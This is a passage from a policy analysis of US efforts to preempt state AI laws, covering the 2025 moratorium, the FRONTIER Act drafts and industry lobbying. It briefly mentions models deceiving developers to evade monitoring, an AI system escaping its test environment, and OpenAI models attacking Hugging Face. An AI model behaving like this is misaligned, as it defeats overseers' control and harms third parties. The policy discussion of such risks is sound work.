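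On Monday Blackburn abandoned the deal. She said the text "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act (MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*). Early on Tuesday 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

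The result was closer than the vote count suggests, because Cruz still had a deal that might have held the day before the vote. Cruz then voted to remove his own provision. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays an account from Neil Chilson, a prominent supporter of the moratorium, that the vote was a way to save face once the provision was going to fail.

The catastrophic-risk groups did a good deal of the organising. ARI says it helped to assemble more than 130 advocacy groups and the 260 state lawmakers who signed its letter, and to gather over 25,000 petitions from voters (MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*). LawAI's analysis is probably the easiest contribution to connect to the result, because it came out the night before Blackburn changed her mind and its argument fits the reason she gave. According to Transformer's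 *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, advocacy groups spent Monday drawing Senate leaders' attention to it. But Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis were reportedly calling Blackburn's office at the same time, and their calls may have mattered more to her.

Hardly anyone in the moratorium debate talked about catastrophic risk. Encode's statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats circulated in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, was about deepfake pornography and fraud. Transformer called the moratorium's defeat a victory for opponents of big technology companies more than for AI safety, and guessed that a moratorium limited to laws like California's vetoed SB 1047 would have passed. Nobody can test that guess, but Blackburn's conduct supports it. She was willing to suspend state frontier laws for five years, and withdrew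 from the deal only when she doubted that it protected children and musicians.

### The defence bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, using the annual defence bill. President Trump endorsed the effort, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, led it with House Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Their main targets were New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Unlike the earlier attempt, some versions would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards.

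The opposition was much the same as in the summer. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, and governors as different as Gavin Newsom of California and Ron DeSantis of Florida. Thirty-six attorneys general, including several from US territories, wrote to congressional leaders defending laws on matters such as explicit deepfakes, voter deception, algorithmic rent-setting and spam calls (National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*). They did not list California's frontier law, then two months old, although California's attorney general signed the letter.

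ARI again worked on the coalition, promoting a letter from more than 290 state lawmakers and pointing readers to a website that tracked opponents of the ban, as MacKenzie describes in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. Unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers also sent letters. Senator Ed Markey asked fellow Democrats to vote against the entire defence bill if it contained preemption.

That threat mattered because the defence bill needs votes from both parties. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that members of the defence committees in both chambers resisted the addition. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. He told reporters that preemption needed "a separate coalition" (PYMNTS). ARI's effect is hard to judge, because the committees had their own reason to keep a divisive measure off their bill and most opponents had already taken a position in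 the summer.

### The executive order and the March recommendations

Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal money. It gave the attorney general thirty days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court on constitutional and other grounds (*AI Policy Newsletter* (2025)). It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some leftover broadband money. DeSantis and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected, and many critics questioned the order's legal basis, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

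The task force could argue that a state law interferes with commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. But in 2012 the Court had struck down another California restriction on selling pig meat, because a federal law expressly overrode state rules on slaughterhouses. This is a large part of why companies want a preemption clause from Congress rather than relying on the courts alone.

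The order also asked White House officials to draft a national standard for Congress. Their draft was not to override state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or how state governments buy and use AI. These exemptions would have reassured some of the people who defeated the moratorium, but frontier safety laws were not exempt. The exemptions also applied only to the proposed legislation, so they did not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

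In recommendations published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. States would not be able to punish developers for crimes that other people commit with their models, but could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers. The White House also asked Congress to pass measures on children's safety and on digital copies of real people. On catastrophic risk, it wanted national security agencies to be able to understand what frontier models can do, but it proposed no safety duties for frontier developers and opposed creating a new AI regulator.

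By June, the White House was negotiating with Blackburn, who had done much to stop the moratorium. In return for some preemption, it would support the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the talks were difficult, partly because the House and Senate disagreed and child-safety groups were uneasy about overriding state laws. That unease was lucky for the catastrophic-risk groups, because a deal of this kind could have persuaded their most useful allies to accept preemption and overridden the state frontier laws, with no federal duty in exchange.

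By September, both chambers also had drafts that paired preemption with frontier safety duties, but Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

### Working out what the trade is worth

An advocate offered such a trade has to compare a federal duty that starts soon with the state laws that would otherwise exist during the preemption period. States have already enacted some of those laws, but the advocate has to guess what else legislatures would pass in the next few years.

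This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose an advocate rates protection against catastrophe in points. The three existing state laws together provide 4 points a year, and a federal law with compulsory audits would provide 7. If states stay free to legislate, they will also pass new laws. With slow AI progress, these are worth 1 point in the first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. With fast progress, the dangers become obvious sooner and the new laws are worth 2, 4 and 8 points in the first three years. A narrow deal overrides only the three existing laws, while a broad deal also blocks the new ones.

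| Deal | Federal duty | Existing state laws lost | New state laws lost | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 3 years | 21 | 12 | 0 | +9 |
| Broad, 3 years, slow progress | 21 | 12 | 6 | +3 |
| Broad, 3 years, fast progress | 21 | 12 | 14 | −5 |
| Broad, 10 years, slow progress | 70 | 40 | 55 | −25 |
| No federal duty, 5 years, slow progress | 0 | 20 | 15 | −35 |

The last row resembles the Blackburn–Cruz compromise of 2025. Because that row has nothing in the first column, no estimate of the other numbers could make it attractive, which helps explain why advocates who disagree about much else could all oppose the compromise. The other rows are closer calls, and reasonable changes to the numbers can reverse their results.

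Fast progress may make the federal duty more valuable too. If the agency could tighten its rules each year, so that the duty was worth 7, 9 and then 11 points, the broad three-year deal would go from −5 to +1. But if officials barely enforced the law and it was worth only 2 points a year, even the narrow deal would lose 6 points.

The table also leaves out what happens when the preemption period ends. In principle, states could then legislate again while the federal duty continued, which makes a short preemption period more attractive. But companies would lobby to renew the preemption, and members of Congress might find it easier to extend an existing clause than to pass a new one. An advocate who expects renewal should evaluate a three-year preemption as if it would last longer.

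States also might not pass the new laws. California and New York both backed away from stricter requirements, though Illinois has since passed an audit law. The trend is toward stricter laws, but only three states' laws support that conclusion.

### The case for each kind of deal

The White House, Cruz and much of the industry support a broad national standard. Their best argument is that AI models are sold nationally and affect national security, so one state should not decide how companies build them for the other forty-nine. Obernolte bases this argument on the Constitution, which gives Congress power over commerce between states. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, adds that small companies, unlike large ones, can't afford the lawyers they would need to follow fifty sets of rules. TechNet, a trade group, argued in 2025 that a pause on state AI laws would also help Congress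 write a federal framework (IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

Some opponents of the moratorium accept part of this case. Mackenzie Arnold, who co-wrote the analysis that undermined Blackburn's deal, argued in December 2026 that controlling a technology so central to national security is a job for Congress, not the states (Arnold and Amdur 2026, *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*). Someone can hold that view and still think a particular preemption clause is too broad.

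The argument about small companies is weaker for state frontier safety laws, which put most of their duties on the largest developers. The conflict between state laws may also be overstated. When Obsolete's writer asked supporters of the moratorium to name two AI laws that a company could not obey at once, Chilson replied that states used 57 different definitions of AI. Differing definitions are a nuisance and an expense, but a company can usually deal with them by following the strictest rule.

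The libertarian Cato Institute wants a national standard with few duties. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, warns that other digital technologies have already shown the United States how costly and confusing a patchwork of state laws is. The more practical argument is that Trump could veto a bill even with Democrats in control of Congress from January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, concludes that light regulation has the best chance of passing. That may be right, but for an advocate, a light federal duty combined with broad preemption is close to the bottom row of the table, so a high chance of passage is a weak reason to support it.

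Charlie Bullock of LawAI proposes that Congress override state laws on frontier audits, safety frameworks and incident reports, and replace them with stronger federal versions. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that states are poorly placed to do this work. The Illinois act leaves auditors competing for the companies' business, which rewards leniency, and the state has little capacity to police them. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones. California's law lets xAI comply with a minimal safety framework. Bullock also wants the federal government to start building expertise now, because it can't do so in a few days once a crisis has begun.

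Bullock supports this narrow trade but opposes the House's June draft as written, because its preemption clause would reach well beyond frontier laws and block state laws that might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. Bullock expects most of the AI safety community, and others such as child-safety advocates, would support the draft or stay neutral if the clause clearly covered only laws like the three frontier acts.

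This deal seems the most persuasive on its merits, but it has a political weakness. The governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups defeated broad preemption because it threatened laws they cared about, and a narrow clause would give them little reason to fight. If companies then weakened the federal duties late in the negotiations, the catastrophic-risk groups might have to resist almost alone, and Transformer's guess about 2025 suggests they would lose. Companies may also think a narrow clause has little value, because it would leave all their other state obligations in place.

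The remaining option is a federal floor, which state laws could exceed. States usually notice harms sooner than Congress, and the Center for American Progress argues that trying different approaches in different states is the best way to find out which AI rules work. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* reported that in June 2026 more than 200 lawmakers from 42 states urged Congress to reject any preemption of state AI laws. They compared AI with social media, where they think years of letting companies write their own rules did lasting damage to families. A floor also protects against federal mistakes, since a state could still require better audits if the federal ones turned out to be useless.

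The main objection to a floor is that it offers companies almost nothing, so they would probably try to stop it, and it would have to pass on public pressure alone. Bullock also thinks waiting is harmful because the executive branch will fill the gap with improvised measures. In June 2026, for instance, Commerce Department export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from the public. But waiting may also get advocates better terms. Each new state law makes a single national rule more valuable to the companies, so they might accept stricter federal duties in 2028 than in 2026. Advocates who expect dangerous systems before then have less reason to wait.

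## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, draft by draft

Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a bill overriding state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a strong supporter of AI oversight, was an unlikely partner. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company shared it only with selected organisations. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that Mythos was her reason for supporting the bill.

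Obernolte, who had backed the 2025 moratorium, conceded audits and reporting duties for the largest developers, and Trahan conceded broad preemption. Bullock describes both as fairly junior members who seem to lack their party leaders' support. Trahan had already faced considerable pushback over preemption by the time the two released their discussion draft on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

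### The export-control order against Anthropic

Mythos also changed the Trump administration's position. Officials who had dismissed national security worries about AI began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. Some considered compulsory licences for frontier models, similar to the approval that new drugs need. Days before the June draft, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, with the National Security Agency testing how well they could hack.

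On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using its export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

Bullock objects mainly to how the government made the order and takes no side on whether it was wise. Officials were apparently caught by surprise. They used powers that Congress had not designed for AI and that may not legally extend to it, and they gave Anthropic no due process. A statute could settle in advance who may restrict a model, on what evidence and for how long.

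This argument can appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who fears a catastrophe wants government powers that will hold up in court, while a company wants a hearing and an end date. But a statute would not make officials more competent. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who would oversee the new system, has generally seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns. An administration that can already take a model off the market within days may see little reason to accept a law that adds conditions.

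### The June draft and its critics

The June draft had 45 sections, on subjects including school lessons about AI and liquid cooling for computers. Some of it came from older bills. DLA Piper, for example, traces the section on CAISI to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a long-standing bipartisan proposal. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and move it out of the standards institute that now houses it.

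CAISI would also license independent verification organizations, outside bodies that audit AI developers. Twice a year, a large developer would need one of them to check whether it had obeyed the law and taken adequate precautions. The draft treats precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could be allowed to carry more risk. An auditor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and there is no agreed method for doing that.

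The timing favoured companies. Safety frameworks and audits would become compulsory a year after enactment and lapse two years later unless Congress renewed them. Preemption would start immediately and lapse on the same date, giving companies three years of relief from state law but about two years of compulsory frameworks and audits. Another clause would forbid any government to regulate companies using information they gave CAISI, which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's role as supervisor of the auditors.

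The House Democratic Commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Labour unions and consumer advocates joined what Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) called a revolt. Some conservatives objected too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", and that many in the industry had wanted a preemption measure.

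Bullock gave a more divided verdict. The draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had published, but passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. Bullock asked the Democratic commission which other bill did meet the moment, since most earlier federal proposals asked very little of anyone. The objections were fairly specific:

- Courts would probably apply the preemption clause to any law that a company could realistically obey only by changing how it trains models. It would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI meant to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many state laws on children's chatbots.
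- The whistleblower section protected only people who reported a violation of federal law. California already protects them, and the section did nothing for an employee who reported a serious danger that broke no law.
- Auditors could find that a company's precautions were inadequate, but the draft did not clearly require the company to fix them.

Trahan's office indicated it might fix the whistleblower and audit sections. It also confirmed part of the first objection, telling the Washington Examiner that the draft would override California's training data law, which requires AI companies to publish summaries of the data they train on and is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

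### What changed in July

The sponsors released the June text to collect comments from industry, researchers and the public, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as H.R. 9925, with the same four co-sponsors as in June. The bill is 74 pages long, down from the draft's 269, because the sponsors kept only the parts on frontier models that fall mainly to the Commerce Department. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced.

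| Subject | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $50 million in annual revenue; "large" above $500 million | Any developer of a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; "large" and "very large" tiers based on revenue and AI spending |
| Safety framework | Large developers, within a year | Large developers, within a year, with minimum contents set by federal rules |
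| Incident reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Audits | Licensed auditor checks both compliance and precautions twice a year | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed body also assesses very large developers' precautions at least twice a year |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a violation of federal law | No section |
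| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, plus emergency orders to restrict or suspend a model |
| Responsible office | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorised | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security, with no general funding authorised |
| Preemption | State laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | State rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

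A developer is "large" under the July bill if, over the past three years, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. "Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are presumably "very large".

The new tiers reduce the duties of some middle-sized companies. The June draft required a developer with $600 million in annual revenue to have a licensed auditor judge its precautions. The July draft requires only the yearly compliance audit, unless the developer is big enough for the top tier. A company that spends billions of dollars on building superintelligence but sells nothing stays in the lowest tier, because it has less than $50 million in revenue. It must publish reports on models it releases and report incidents, but it needs no safety framework or audit.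 Catastrophic-risk advocates may worry more about such a company than about one with a popular chatbot.

The preemption clause became narrower but permanent. It now applies to three subjects, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the kind the clause is meant to preempt. States could still protect children from AI, enforce general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. California's training-data law would probably survive, since it is not about catastrophic risk. States could not require a developer to get a licence aimed at catastrophic risk before releasing a model. They could perhaps still ban releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, because a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A court might disagree.

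### The clauses taken from state laws

Bullock says some of the June draft's transparency provisions are copied almost word for word from California's SB 53. The shared text includes the definition of a foundation model and most of the list of what a safety framework must cover. The two texts also require very similar reports on new models, including the languages a model supports and the kinds of output it produces. Both forbid false statements about catastrophic risk but excuse those made reasonably and in good faith. Both let companies redact trade secrets from published documents if they keep the originals for five years.

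In July the sponsors moved closer to California's wording in two places. They restored the condition that the harm must come from "a single incident", which was missing from the June draft. They also added California's clause on models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring. Such deception now counts as an incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

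The July bill goes beyond California's SB 53 in other ways. SB 53 covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The July bill covers any help with those weapons that is not publicly available, and it adds cyber weapons to the list. It also drops SB 53's condition that the theft of model weights counts as an incident only if somebody is hurt, so a company would have to report a theft even if no one had yet used the stolen model.

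The 72-hour deadline matches those in New York and Illinois, and the July bill's requirement that large developers file a statement of ownership resembles New York's. The rule that an auditor's pay may not depend on the result resembles Illinois'. The licensed assessors and the emergency orders have no equivalent in the three state laws. If passed, the bill would override much of the state law that its text came from. Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, can claim some indirect influence on the federal wording even if it suggested no clauses to Obernolte or Trahan.

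### One developer's year

Suppose the bill has been law for several years and every deadline has passed. A private company that trains frontier models, has had $20 billion in revenue over three years and has spent $30 billion on AI is a very large developer, so the duties of all three tiers apply to it.

In January the company pays a fee and renews its disclosure statement, which lists everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. It may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement, and the penalty is $10,000 for each day without one. It also reviews its safety framework, which it must do at least once a year. If it makes a significant change to how it manages catastrophic risk, it must publish its reasons within thirty days.

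On 1 March the licensed verification organization sends its assessment to the company and the under secretary at the same time. After having access to staff, systems and unredacted records, it finds that the company's monitoring of models used internally is too weak. The company has until 15 March to describe what it will do. The verification organization then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the company must send the under secretary a report that includes this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. The process repeats by September at the latest.

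In May the company releases a new model. By the release date, it publishes a report on the model's intended uses, the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. Every three months it also sends the under secretary a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, unless the two have agreed on another schedule.

If security staff find good evidence at 9 a.m. on 5 August that someone has copied the model's weights, the company must report it by 9 a.m. on 8 August. If the theft puts lives in imminent danger, the company must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The under secretary can order an extra assessment. If the verification organization decides that its earlier findings no longer hold, it must send a supplementary report within seven days.

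A third party conducts a compliance audit each autumn to check whether the company followed its own framework, while the verification organization judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are adequate. The bill is unclear on whether the same firm may do both jobs.

Most of this work is paperwork, which a company that spends billions on AI can easily afford. The bill's effect therefore depends heavily on the verification organizations. Each company chooses and pays its own, so it may pick a lenient one. The under secretary must revoke an organization's licence if models it verified are found to have inadequate precautions. In July the sponsors added an exception for cases where the organization had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the company failed to make it. This gives verification organizations a strong reason to report problems in writing.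 The threat of a lawsuit adds little to that incentive, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed organization only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

The company could also ignore the advice and answer the March assessment by saying that it will change nothing. The verification organization would call that response inadequate, its opinion would go to the under secretary, and the public would see most of the assessment. But the bill only clearly fines companies for failing to respond, not for an inadequate response. Bullock's objection to the June audits therefore still applies unless the danger is serious enough for an emergency order.

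### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill does not require an incident first. A verification organization that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

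The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both in an emergency. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days after that to decide. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, though the secretary can renew it with new findings. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but no court can stop a provisional order except on a constitutional claim.

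The word "imminent" may limit the secretary's power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of mass harm. A model that could foreseeably help somebody build a biological weapon therefore arguably presents an imminent risk every day. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but the secretary would still have a lot of discretion to act.

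The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the June order against Anthropic, though the sponsors do not mention it in their announcement. The limit might be easy to avoid, since an administration could, for example, say it was acting against foreign espionage and rely on export controls as before.

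Anthropic's model was unavailable for nineteen days in June. Under the July bill, a provisional order could have kept it unavailable for as long without a decision from anyone outside the Commerce Department. Anthropic would still have been better off, because it would have been told the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it. It could also have asked for the order to end and been entitled to an answer within fourteen days. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

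### How far the changes followed the criticism

The sponsors gave their critics some credit. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, attributes the narrower preemption and the sharper auditing and reporting provisions to seven weeks of feedback. In her office's announcement, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates." Obernolte's statement there did not thank anyone. None of the sponsors said which comment led to which clause, so the table separates what they credited from what is only a plausible guess.

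| Change in July | What came before it | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption covers only catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Bullock asked for almost exactly this; many others opposed the broad clause | Sponsors credit feedback in general |
| The verification organization's opinion on the company's response, already required in June, is due within seven days | Bullock objected that companies could ignore auditors | Sponsors credit feedback on auditing, but a deadline does little to meet this objection |
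| Incident reports due in 72 hours | New York and Illinois already had this deadline | Sponsors credit feedback on reporting, but not on this point |
| Harm must come from a single incident | Future of Privacy Forum noted the omission | Inferred |
| Emergency orders, with limits on other executive action | Bullock criticised the improvised order of 12 June | Inferred |
| Whistleblower section removed | Bullock asked for a stronger one | The change goes the other way |

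The link is strongest for preemption. Bullock had described a one-for-one exchange of state frontier laws for federal ones, and according to the sponsors' summary, the new clause matches preemption to the subjects the bill covers. But unions, consumer groups and Democratic colleagues had also attacked the old clause, and pressure from any of them might have been enough to change it. Restoring the single-incident condition narrows the definition of catastrophic risk, so companies had at least as much reason to ask for it as advocates did.

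Recent news may also have prompted some of the changes. At the launch, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. But the emergency section alone is about sixteen pages long, so the sponsors had probably drafted most of it before then.

The sponsors were cutting the draft down to its Commerce Department parts, and they probably removed the whistleblower section because it would have sent complaints to the Labor Department. Grassley's separate bill still includes the protection Bullock wants. State whistleblower laws would probably survive, because none of the three preempted subjects clearly includes them.

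Less than a week after the bill's introduction, Trahan's office published reactions from ten people and organisations. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though still flawed and hard to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode found it meaningfully better than the June draft. Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI called it imperfect but the strongest federal frontier bill so far, and said Congress should have had standards for testing models before release a year earlier. A sponsor's collection of praise naturally leaves out opponents. This one has no statement from ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or any union, but their absence alone doesn't show what they thought of the bill.

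### Objections to the July text

AVERI, the institute that studies audits, supported the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements were ready. The bill has no such delay. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the states would lose their powers that day, but the mechanism for reporting incidents to the under secretary would not have to exist until 28 August, and large developers would not need a federal safety framework until March 2028. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verification organization after the first one with room for clients was licensed, so if that happened in January 2028, the duty would begin in January 2029.

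The states might keep more power than the sponsors intend. The clause bars state requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that its obligations are not new because they predate the federal law. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but judges do not have to follow it. Deleting "new" from the clause would settle the question.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the June draft had a long section on CAISI's duties, hiring and money, while the July bill doesn't mention CAISI. The bill creates the new under secretary in a single definition and authorises no money beyond the registration fees, which may cover only the cost of registration. Yet this official has 180 days to write three sets of rules and must then judge whether private assessors are competent. The removal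 of the CAISI section matters to advocates who see building expertise inside the government as a main reason for a federal law.

The LessWrong post also notes that the under secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power. The drafting also seems hasty, as the clause on changing thresholds refers to lettered subsections of a section whose definitions are numbered. A court could probably work out what Congress meant, but a company fighting a costly rule could dispute the clause's meaning.

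After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor who had called frontier AI "a four-alarm fire", pushed to add containment language at a September markup (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The July text would probably have required OpenAI to report that attack as a loss of control. It has no specific standard for keeping a model inside a test environment, although the under secretary could perhaps add one to the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

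### Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI Act outline

On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan published revisions to H.R. 9925 without Obernolte, its lead sponsor. The revisions do not change the bill itself. A committee would have to adopt them, or a member introduce them as a new bill. A new bill is much more likely because the current Congress ends on 3 January.

Trahan will then be in the House majority, so her preferred text may have a better chance of a markup than the joint bill had. To become law, it would still need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature, and Obernolte's sponsorship of the joint bill was some of the best evidence that Republicans could accept rules like these. The July bill remains the clearest record of what the two sponsors could agree on.

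On the same day, another bipartisan group, Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA), released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a broad bill, whereas Obernolte and Trahan had spent the summer narrowing theirs.

An outline comes at an earlier stage than the June discussion draft, and members can agree on one fairly easily. The hardest disputes over the Obernolte–Trahan texts were about exact wording, such as how far "specifically regulating" would reach, and similar disputes over the SAFE AI Act can't really begin until its sponsors publish legislative text. The two efforts may also merge. In September, Beyer and Trahan had already led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan,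 Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

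## What AI companies ask Congress for

AI companies lobby on the same frontier AI bills as catastrophic-risk advocates and spend far more, but they do not all want the same law. Anthropic has asked Congress to require testing of its own models, while Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have mostly fought state regulation.

### What the companies spend

Issue One, a campaign group that signed the September coalition letter, published what six companies spent on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. The figures for 2025 come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

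| Company | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $3.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | over $1 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | not given | $1.2 million |

The six companies spent almost $19 million on lobbying in one quarter of 2026. The reported totals for ARI, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode add up to about $3 million, and some of those totals cover a year or more. The companies paid 324 lobbyists in the same quarter, according to Issue One, or about three for every five voting members of Congress. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, lists Andreessen Horowitz among the ten technology companies that lobbied most in 2025.

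Meta's spending hardly changed in the third quarter, but the figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are less consistent. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put their combined spending at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. But Issue One's second-quarter figures for the three total only $4.4 million, and a 23% rise would bring that to $5.4 million. POGO may have added the separate reports of outside lobbying firms, which could count some payments twice.

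These totals probably overstate the gap between companies' and advocates' spending on frontier bills. Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on copyright, digital taxes, privacy and many other subjects, and their filings don't show how much they spent on each subject or which side they took. Anthropic's smaller budget may be more relevant, since Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company's lobbyists concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues.

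In other ways, the filings understate the companies' influence. Trade associations report their lobbying under their own names, and the filings don't count campaign money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms.

Anthropic has paid lobbyists to ask for some regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

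### Where the companies disagree

The industry was already divided over the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against it, which annoyed White House officials, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state-level regulation.

The table lists the companies' main public positions. Google's and OpenAI's positions on liability and chips come partly from 2025 and may have changed since. A dash means that a company has not been prominent on that subject.

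| Company | Federal preemption | Audits and pre-release testing | Liability | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Narrow, and only with a strong federal law | Compulsory testing and outside evaluation | Compliance should not give immunity | Tight limits on sales to China |
| OpenAI | National rules in place of state ones | Voluntary in 2025; a framework with obligations in 2026 | Has backed limits on developers' liability | Limits on China, easier sales to allies |
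| Google | Federal law should override state frontier laws | Voluntary testing with CAISI | Developers should not answer for others' misuse | Lighter burdens on cloud companies |
| Microsoft | – | Voluntary testing with CAISI; backed licensing in 2023 | – | Supported the GAIN AI Act |
| Meta | Opposes state-level regulation | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | One federal rule, not fifty state ones | – | – | Opposes most limits on its sales |
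| Andreessen Horowitz | Washington should govern model development | Prefers rules on harmful uses | Punish whoever misuses a model | – |

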